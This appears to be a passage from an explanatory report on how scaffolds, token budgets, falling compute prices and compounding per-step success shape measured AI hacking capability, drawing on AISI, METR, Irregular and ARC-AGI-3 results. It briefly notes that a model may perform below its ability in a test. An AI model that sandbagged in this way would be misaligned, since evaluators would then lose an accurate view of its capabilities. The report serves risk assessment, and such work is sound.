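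Those products may have been at a disadvantage, because people normally check in on them as they work and METR's tests ran unattended. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. METR also compared good scaffolds with one another, so its result does not mean that a model would do as well with a poor one. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with the simpler of METR's two scaffolds and GPT-5 did better with the more complicated one. The AI Security Institute likewise warns that elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so testers cannot rely on one good scaffold for every model.

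Small models can depend on the scaffold far more than large ones. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of six scaffolds in which one lightweight coding model's success rate varied by up to 44 percentage points. Small open-weight models are also the easiest for an offender to run in private.

A higher score can mean that a model succeeds more often on tasks it could already do, or that it can now do new ones. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, separated the two by giving models many attempts at each task. On a test of predicting criminal charges, a 20-billion-parameter model with an optimised scaffold beat a 120-billion-parameter model from the same family by 16 points on a single attempt. The lead disappeared by 11 attempts, and after 64 the larger model had solved 60% of the tasks at least once, against 56% for the smaller. The scaffold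 mostly made the small model more reliable. The small model could already solve 53 of the 100 tasks at least once in 64 attempts without the scaffold, and adding it gained seven tasks and lost four.

These results also show that the compute-equivalent gain depends on the number of attempts allowed. With a single attempt, the scaffold would be worth more than the whole difference in training compute between the two models, while with 64 attempts it would be worth less. The appropriate number of attempts for assessing an attacker depends on the crime. A scaffold that mainly makes success more frequent may add little for an attacker who can easily retry and recognise a success, but an attacker who gets only one chance needs that reliability.

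Scaffolds can let a model do new tasks by helping it find information it would otherwise miss. One question in Kim and colleagues' tests was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. With the original scaffold, the model repeated the question as its second search and never reached the right page in 128 attempts. With the optimised scaffold, it searched for the producer's name and answered correctly 122 times. On the hard questions of that test, however, the small model did not outscore a larger model with the original scaffold, whichever scaffold the small model used.

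### The same model on two harnesses

One of the largest recent differences comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on another, the Provider Adapter.

The harnesses differ in what information the model keeps. On the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. The two headline scores used different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts, so the rows below give a fairer comparison.

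| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the score with the adapter was 36 points higher than on the Standard harness, although the adapter run cost less (about $17,000, compared with about $26,000). The lowest score with the adapter was 34 points above the highest score on the Standard harness.

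ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. It uses the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, and it cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The result is therefore strong evidence that test conditions affect how well a model does, but it doesn't show that better memory would improve a model's performance in cyberattacks by 36 points.

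OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed its history. On the official harness, the model had to work out the game again after every move. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra make the explanation credible.

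It is debatable whether such a gain counts as an enhancement. OpenAI trains its models to use retained reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so the official harness had removed a feature that ordinary customers had. When skills are trained into a model, a clever new scaffold may improve its performance less, and an unsuitable one may reduce it more. An evaluator who tests for dangerous capabilities with a generic scaffold could therefore underestimate what a present-day customer can do with the default settings, as well as what a future expert attacker could do. A model may also perform below its ability in a test, which widens the elicitation gap further.

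Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress between models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as did the outlet's own launch coverage. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. In the notation of the first section, the reports compared C(old model, old methods) with C(new model, new methods) and credited the entire difference to the model.

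### Newer methods on older and smaller models

The most direct way to measure what better methods add is to apply them to an existing model. Project Naptime did this with GPT-4 Turbo, and its scaffold raised the model's score on finding and exploiting software flaws. More recently, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reported that score for Anthropic's Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. Strands Agents was testing its own product, and the comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same games. If the comparison holds up, an earlier model could match Astra's best result with no further training.

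A dispute about software flaws shows how hard such tests are to interpret. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model that had found serious flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old. The security company AISLE then gave several of the showcased flaws to small, cheap models that anyone could use. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them used only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one). A subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was much harder, and only one model recovered the full chain of reasoning.

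Fort argues that the advantage in finding flaws lies in the system around the model and the expertise built into it. However, in its tests of open models, his team isolated the relevant function and explained its context, whereas Mythos had to find the function in a far larger body of code. Fort says that his tests do not show open models discovering and exploiting a flaw from beginning to end, and that none of them produced the step Mythos had used to turn the FreeBSD flaw into a working attack.

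Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test closer to the original task. Semgrep, which sells software for scanning code, asked five models, including three leading commercial ones, to find the same two flaws in the complete files that contained them. Each model had eight attempts at each flaw. The models named the right function as their main finding and explained part of what was wrong in only three of the 80 attempts. When Semgrep supplied just the flawed FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the mechanism in all 16 of their attempts. The models' performance thus depended heavily on how much of the search Semgrep had done for them.

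A scaffold could do that part of the search by going through a program one function at a time, which cheap models make affordable, but the models can report flaws that don't exist. After a reader pointed out this problem, Fort's team gave six models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. Only one model correctly identified the code as safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. If a program had 100,000 functions and ten real flaws, a model that wrongly flagged a tenth of the sound functions would produce about 10,000 false reports, with at most ten real ones among them. A repaired function closely resembles a flawed one, so the error rate on ordinary code may be lower, but an attacker would still need a way to check the reports.

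The failures Semgrep reported are also inconclusive, because Semgrep used one simple prompt. Semgrep found that models did better when conventional software first picked out suspicious places for them to examine, which partly supports Fort's view of the surrounding system.

The public debate went beyond what the tests had measured. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that people cited AISLE's work as if anyone could point a cheap model at a large program and make the same discoveries. Fort replied in the essay's comments that critics were confusing his small experiments with AISLE's working system, which he considers to have a record equal to that of Mythos. The company counts more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. But that system has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its record is evidence of what a good system can do, not what a small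 model can do inside one. To measure that, researchers would have to put an old model into the complete system, give it software with unpublished flaws, and count the false alarms as well as the discoveries.

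## How computing spent on a task changes measured capability

A model's score also depends on how long evaluators let it work. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while working on a task, and evaluators usually count it in tokens. Most tests limit it by tokens, time, money or turns (steps in which the model acts and sees the result). A model that fails a task may lack the skill, or it may have reached the limit before finishing.

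People can spend the same amount of test-time compute serially or in parallel. In serial use, the model makes one long attempt, during which it can explore and find and correct its mistakes. In parallel use, it makes many shorter attempts that share no information, and the user needs only one to succeed.

The better choice depends on why short attempts fail. Suppose that a model succeeds in 5% of attempts when each may use 2 million tokens, and that the user has 50 million tokens to spend on one task. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance, the probability that at least one of 25 short attempts succeeds is

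1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%.

But an average of 5% could also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, because the others take more than 2 million tokens of work. In that case, 25 short attempts at one of those others will all fail, and only a longer attempt can succeed.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares one long attempt at a task with ten short ones that share the same total token budget, counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models have to change real software, it raised the score only from 67.3% to 70.1%. It helped there only when the total budget was above about 23 million tokens, because with less, each short attempt ended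 too soon. Hacking, which the comparison did not include, resembles the software tasks in that each step changes the system the model faces at the next.

To show how success depends on the budget, evaluators can record when each success occurs and plot

S(t) = attempts that have succeeded within t tokens / all attempts.

A capability curve shows how a model's score changes with the computing spent on a task. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model could achieve with more computing. Evaluators usually derive the whole curve from long attempts, so it may understate what the model can do on a small budget, because a model told to finish within 2 million tokens, for example, might work differently.

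### Hacking tasks with 50 million tokens

In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking skills, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. They let models released through November 2025 work far longer than usual on their private hacking tasks, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Software condensed the record of earlier work so that a model could continue after filling its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

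Stopping a test early used to make little difference, because many models soon lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from an error. The recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical tests allow. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues give the suite's size as 71 tasks, so evaluators who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded about six tasks as beyond every model.

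McFadyen and colleagues later examined ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on this suite. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, but the criterion was lenient. It required a gain of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is 0.3 points over the last doubling. Each model made five attempts at each of 71 tasks, so 0.3 points is about one extra success in 355 attempts. A gain that small could easily be luck for a single model, but luck is a less likely explanation when all ten models show it and some tasks are solved only late in a run.

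AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with the 50-million-token limit, and less than $60 for the most expensive. Most of those tokens are not new text, because an agent sends its history back to the model at every turn. Providers charge much less for text they have already processed, known as cached input. In coding runs with the model Kimi K3 at low reasoning effort, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that cached input made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost, while the model's own output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. At that rate, the model would write less than 2 million tokens in a 50-million-token run. Studies that count cached tokens therefore report much larger budgets than studies that leave them out, although, as *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) argues, the choice shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape.

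### The cost of a success

Irregular proposed cost per success as a measure of whether an attack is economically feasible. It is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. The table uses invented success rates for a difficult task and a price of 20 cents per million tokens, based on AISI's average of $10 for 50 million tokens. It assumes every attempt uses its full budget.

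| Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $1 | 1 | $100 |
| 20 million | $4 | 16 | $25 |
| 50 million | $10 | 30 | $33 |
| 100 million | $20 | 32 | $63 |

As the token limit for each attempt increases, the cost per success first falls and then rises. At 5 million tokens, nearly every attempt ends before it can succeed, so the money spent on it is wasted. At 100 million, most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already taken a wrong approach or reached a problem the model cannot solve. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on subsets of difficult challenges.

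AISI suggests that evaluators look for the token budget at the bottom of the curve, where each success costs least, to avoid paying for unproductive tokens. That budget can be too small for assessing misuse. In the table it is 20 million tokens, but raising it to 50 million nearly doubles the successes and increases the cost of each only from $25 to $33. A criminal who will take any victim has reason to stay near the lower budget. An intruder who wants to enter one particular company will pay for longer attempts as long as the expected gain exceeds the cost, and either amount is negligible for a valuable target.

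Costs also vary widely around the average. Irregular's average cost per run was under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, but it approached $100 for a few. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use in coding tasks differed greatly between problems and between repeated runs on the same problem. An offender with $20 might therefore succeed on a task that costs $100 on average, or fail on one that usually costs $5.

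### Extending a curve beyond the test

To show why the budget matters for decisions, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If success rises with the logarithm of the budget, the gain per doubling is

(30 − 5) / log₂(50/2) = 25 / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 percentage points.

Doubling the budget twice more, from 50 million to 200 million tokens, would raise the success rate from 30% to about 41% (30 + 2 × 5.4). At 20 cents per million tokens, each attempt would cost about $40. A developer with a danger threshold of 40% would judge the model safe at the smaller budget and dangerous at the larger one.

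The same line fails when extended far enough. At 1 million tokens, it gives a success rate slightly below zero. It reaches 100% only after 13 more doublings, at about 410 billion tokens and $82,000 an attempt. A logarithmic line can fit the middle of a curve, but two points are too few to determine the range over which it fits.

AISI warns that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely. If the 5% and the 30% came from separate batches of 100 attempts, sampling error alone means the true gain could plausibly be about 3 to 7.5 points per doubling. The forecast for 200 million tokens also starts from the uncertain 30%, so it would range from roughly 28% to 54% even if the logarithmic pattern held perfectly.

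Measured capability may not keep rising as more computing is spent on a task. The model may lack knowledge it needs to finish the task, however long it searches, or it may already have solved everything in the test suite that it can. The test can also cause a plateau, through a time limit or through software that loses important details when it condenses the history of the model's work. In that case, an attacker with a better scaffold could get past the plateau.

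As computing increases, success rates may also level off sooner in real attacks than in tests. Many hacking tests use undefended systems, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders. Without defenders, a model can fail for hours and lose only tokens, but in a monitored company network every additional hour gives the defenders another chance to notice the intruder and shut him out.

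### How the budget changes the measured trend

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) converted these gains into time horizons for narrow hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

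A small token budget lowers measured success most on long tasks, because they require more tokens. AISI found the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each of 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. This minimum rose with the time a skilled person would need, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1, so doubling a task's length multiplied the minimum by about 1.6 to 2. Individual tasks varied a good deal around this trend. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions, and AISI estimates that a week-long task would take billions. No model finished AISI's simulated company attack, "The Last Ones", with fewer than 30 million tokens.

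Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the effect of using more compute on the same task from the fact that longer tasks need more tokens, even when a model works efficiently. Using more compute on a task of fixed length may bring much worse returns. In Redwood's example, an eightfold increase in compute only doubles the time horizon. The time horizon of AISI's frontier models grew sevenfold with 20 times the budget, which at a constant rate is nearly fourfold for every eightfold increase. This is probably because a budget of 2.5 million tokens cut off many attempts that were going well. Once a budget is large enough for most such attempts to finish, further increases may bring returns closer to Redwood's example.

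Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, so the budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every eight months at the small budget, a trend 60% steeper would double it every five months (8/1.6). Over a year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the small budget and 5.3-fold at the large one. Projections of future misuse based on tests at a small, fixed budget may therefore start too low and rise too slowly.

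McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations task by task, counting a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeded in at least two of five attempts, to exclude lucky results. On the hacking suite, newer models reached more tasks, especially hard ones, succeeded on them more consistently, and used fewer output tokens. On the other benchmarks, the reductions in token use were less consistent than the gains in reach. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* offers the explanation that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, brings new tasks within reach largely by teaching the model to work productively for longer. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

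### Where more computing adds little

The clearest exception is HealthBench, where models answer medical questions and a grader scores the answers against criteria written by doctors. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, and all of their scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Raising the budget to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points.

HealthBench scores improved when models could submit many answers, partly because the scoring counted the best one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted the first or last answer instead, scores fell more on HealthBench than on any other benchmark, because models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who cannot tell which answer is best doesn't benefit from having it among the others.

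Feedback had a similar effect on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated attempts added 25 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct and 9 when it did not. Models also received feedback on whether they had succeeded in AISI's hacking tests. That is fairly realistic for an intruder, who can usually see whether a password works or a program has given them control. It would be unrealistic for someone seeking advice on growing a pathogen, who may have to wait for a laboratory result to learn that the advice was wrong. AISI likewise expects extra computing to help most where an agent can run code or test an exploit, and little where feedback is weak or absent. The gains from extra computing in hacking tests are therefore poor evidence of how much it would help with biological misuse.

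The measured gain on software tasks depends on the starting budget. In the July study, raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. But McFadyen and colleagues found that going beyond the largest budgets already in common use added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro (from 16 to 30 million tokens) and 1.3 on TerminalBench (from 7.3 to 10 million). AISI had also noted in March that METR's results suggest performance on some software tasks stops improving at high budgets.

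The effect of added computing varies even within computer security. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of offensive hacking tasks, rose with both the money and the tokens spent. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive work, the best-scoring model used a smaller budget than some others, and a larger budget did not meaningfully improve results. If other tests confirm the difference, cheaper computing would help attackers more than defenders, but one benchmark of each kind is weak evidence.

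Using test-time compute to make a weak model match a strong one is also unreasonably expensive. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much test-time compute to perform as well. It also finds that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined, and that larger models gain more per token on long, hard tasks. An offender who runs a small model at home to avoid a provider's safeguards would therefore get the least help from extra compute on long, hard tasks, even though he needs it most there.

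### What falling prices do for a misuser's budget

Almost any criminal can already afford $10 an attempt, and those who use stolen accounts may pay nothing. Even a billion tokens, the amount a recent model used on a test of rebuilding existing programs, would cost about $200 at AISI's average price. An evaluator who wants reliable figures has to pay more than an attacker who needs one success. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks, at $10 an attempt, cost $3,550 per model. An attacker may also benefit from somebody else's work. In RAND's tests, one model saved time and money by building on another model's progress in breaking into the same system.

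The price per token at a given level of capability has fallen sharply. According to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a slower decline for more recent models. Zhu combined posted prices with benchmark scores and estimated that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The estimate ranged from 29% to 59%, depending on which benchmarks he used and how he treated errors in the scores. The prices of particular models barely moved, so nearly all the benefit went to people who switched to newer ones. Zhu's price index did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

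The cost of a completed task matters more to a misuser than the price per token, because newer models may use more tokens. *The Plunging Price of Thought* (Emberson and Roodman, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, including the tokens used, had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, reached a certain score at an average of 30 cents a question, and in 2026 GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents. Costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slowed to 32% a quarter two years later.

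These figures apply to someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, and they come from tests in maths, science and games. Developers may also have trained models for such tests. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* adds that cheaper capability does not guarantee lower prices for users or wider access. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task across the market but could not establish whether it had risen or fallen, mainly because he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used. His data covered 14 of the 87 models used in Epoch AI's estimate, so they do not refute it.

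The next table applies the different rates to AISI's illustrative model, which succeeds 30% of the time for $10. The last column assumes that the model's success rate continues to rise by 5.4 percentage points each time the amount of computing that $10 buys doubles.

| What falls in price | Fall in one year | Cost of the same attempt a year later | Success rate for $10 a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
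| Tokens from the same model | 7% | $9.30 | 31% |
| Tokens at equal capability | 40% | $6.00 | 34% |
| Reaching an equal benchmark score | 92% (thirteenfold) | $0.77 | 50% |

The middle row assumes that a newer model of equal capability uses as many tokens as the old one, and the bottom row assumes that hacking gets cheaper as fast as answering test questions does. The range is wide because no published price series covers hacking tasks. If prices stay flat, as Zhu found for early 2026, the success rate stays at 30%.

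Because the success rate rises only with the logarithm of spending, lower prices increase the number of attempts an offender can make much more than the success rate of each attempt. With $1,000, a gang can make 100 attempts at $10 each and expect 30 successes. If costs fell thirteenfold, the same money would pay for 1,300 such attempts, and the gang could expect about 390 successes if it could find that many similar targets. If it instead made 100 attempts with thirteen times as much computing each, it could expect about 50. Cheaper computing therefore favours offenders who look for many easy victims. An offender with one difficult target gains mainly if the task was already solvable but required more computing than he could afford.

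## Why a small improvement can make a long attack feasible

Breaking into a company's network takes many actions, most of which depend on earlier ones. An intruder has to find a weakness, exploit it, steal a password, move to another machine, and carry on until he controls what he came for. If a task needs n steps in a row, and each succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, the whole task succeeds with probability

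pⁿ.

If a model has a 90% chance of completing each of an attack's 32 independent steps, its chance of completing the whole attack is 0.9³² ≈ 3%. Raising the chance at each step to 98% raises the chance of completing the attack to 0.98³² ≈ 52%. A test of single steps would show a gain of 8 percentage points, but the complete attack is about 15 times as likely to succeed because the model fails at one step in fifty instead of one in ten.

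A forecaster who watches only completed attacks may get no warning of this. If attackers make 20 attempts with the weaker model, there is a 50% chance that none succeeds, and the forecaster might conclude that AI cannot carry out such attacks. With the next model, about ten of 20 attempts would succeed.

Records of individual steps would have been more informative. At 90% success per step, an attempt gets through about nine steps on average before it fails, so 20 attempts include about 190 tries at individual steps, of which 19 fail. From these records, the forecaster could have estimated p at 90%, give or take 4 points. The forecaster could then have used the formula to calculate that halving the failure rate to 5% raises the whole attack's chance of success to 19%, and that cutting the failure rate to 2% raises it to 52%.

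### Retries, substitutes and blocking steps

The formula assumes that one failure ends the attempt and that the steps are independent and equally hard. Real attacks rarely meet these conditions. The table shows what happens to an invented 32-step attack when some of these assumptions change.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 90% at every step | 3% |
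| 98% at every step | 52% |
| 90% at every step, with one retry each | 72% |
| 98% at 31 steps, 5% at one | 3% |
| 100% at 31 steps, 5% at one | 5% |
| 98% at 31 steps, 50% at one | 27% |

One retry at each step helps the attacker more than the improvement from 90% to 98%. If the two tries are independent, both fail only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the attacker gets past each step 99% of the time. A substitute, such as a second account whose password he could steal, has the same effect. A model that learns to notice and repair its mistakes can therefore become much more dangerous even if its first tries are no better. The gain is smaller when both tries fail for the same reason, for instance because the model has misunderstood the system. RAND's tests showed that attackers may not have to start again after a failed attempt.

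Steps can also be harder in combination than alone. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they must put the tasks in sequence, follow a branching operation or fix their own errors. Multiplying the scores from separate tasks would then overestimate the chance of completing an attack. The benchmark instead uses complete scenarios based on attack trees, diagrams that record what must be in place before each step can begin.

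The formula can also underestimate how often attacks succeed, because some targets are easier than others. If a model succeeds at 98% of steps on half of all networks and at 82% on the other half, the average is still 90%, but it completes 26% of attacks instead of 3%. Nearly all of the completed attacks are on the easier half.

In the fourth row of the table, one step blocks most attempts. The attack succeeds 3% of the time, as in the first row, so we can't tell the two cases apart by counting completed attacks. Perfecting the other 31 steps would raise the success rate only to 5%, while raising the hard step to 50% would bring it to 27%. Records of individual steps would show which case applies, because most failed attempts in the fourth row would fail at the same step.

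### What happened on "The Last Ones"

AISI records progress in this way on its cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which it tests attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections, according to The Decoder. The model starts without login credentials and has to find flaws, steal credentials and move between machines until it has taken over the network. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that it would take people 20 hours.

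In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, up from the 2 of 10 given in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

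These figures allow a rough check of the formula. If each attempt had ended at its first failed step, a constant p of 95.3% would produce Opus's average of 16 steps, and 97.6% would produce Mythos Preview's 22. A difference of about 2 points would therefore explain the gap between the two models. But at those rates, Opus should have finished about two of its ten attempts and Mythos Preview four or five. Opus finished none and Mythos Preview finished three. The samples are too small to reject the formula, though both shortfalls would be expected if some late steps are harder than the early ones. In the actual test, a model could also keep trying until it had used 100 million tokens, so the percentages reflect recovery from errors as well as accuracy.

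Until April, the number of completed attacks would have been zero for every model. The step counts showed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway, although half of the steps may not be half of the difficulty.

The later checkpoint's improvement from three completions to six is weak evidence by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a difference at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time. The results on "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, are better evidence, because the later checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one had never completed it. AISI explained that the earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

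"Cooling Tower" has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), yet it went unsolved for longer than the 32-step attack, "The Last Ones". The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to difficulty when the steps differ in size. By the formula, finishing 3 of 10 attempts corresponds to a success rate per step of about 96% on "The Last Ones" but only 84% on "Cooling Tower".

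Hard steps may remain on the longer range too. McFadyen and colleagues found that the later checkpoint's average levelled off before 100 million tokens, with some of the 32 steps still incomplete. A larger token budget alone might not have made the failed attempts succeed.

Both ranges are small, undefended networks, and AISI assumes that the attacker already has initial access. Nothing happens to a model that sets off an alert, so it can retry a failed step, while an intruder in a monitored network might get only one try. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

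Attackers could get further with each attempt while the number of completed catastrophes stays at zero. Epoch AI recounts that some sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and note that GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to anyone who predicted immediate disaster, but it doesn't show whether attackers are getting further.

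### From no successes to all of them

In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for attackers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

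Tests of single skills had shown much smaller differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws. Compounding would produce this pattern. However, Irregular's tasks are not the steps of Zero Energy, and a score of 100% can hide further improvement because the test has no harder tasks.

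Compounding may also be only part of the explanation. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI said that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. If GPT-5.6 Sol could not do some of this at all, the newer models got past a step that had stopped it, instead of becoming slightly more reliable at every step. A forecaster could have missed that even with good records of the older model's progress, because those records would not have shown when a model would get past that step.

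The result has limits. A misconfigured router shortened the attack by letting the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% for evading detection, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Difficulty evading detection may therefore still limit attacks on a well-monitored network, even when a model has the other skills it needs.

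### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers had already debated whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

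Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability of roughly pᴸ. This is the formula for the long attack, with tokens in place of steps. When they instead scored GPT-3's answers by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. Using larger test sets, they also found that some small models that had seemed to score zero were occasionally right.

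Wei and colleagues acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, but they doubted that it explained every sudden jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) later supported that doubt. It found that on some tasks, even under continuous scoring, models performed no better than chance until their error in predicting training text fell below a threshold. Some jumps therefore come from the scoring method, while others may reflect a skill the models previously lacked.

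Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) applied the compounding argument to long tasks in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a model must succeed on the whole task with probability s, the longest task it can manage has

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a 50% chance of success, this gives about 7 steps at p = 90%, 34 at 98% and 69 at 99%. Once a model is accurate, halving its error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can complete, so progress that looks slow on short tasks can be fast on long ones.

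They tested this by giving models the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so that the models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy declined as the task went on, and models made more mistakes when the text they were reading contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models still had this problem, but reasoning before each answer greatly reduced it. Assuming a constant p is therefore too simple, even for a task whose steps are all alike.

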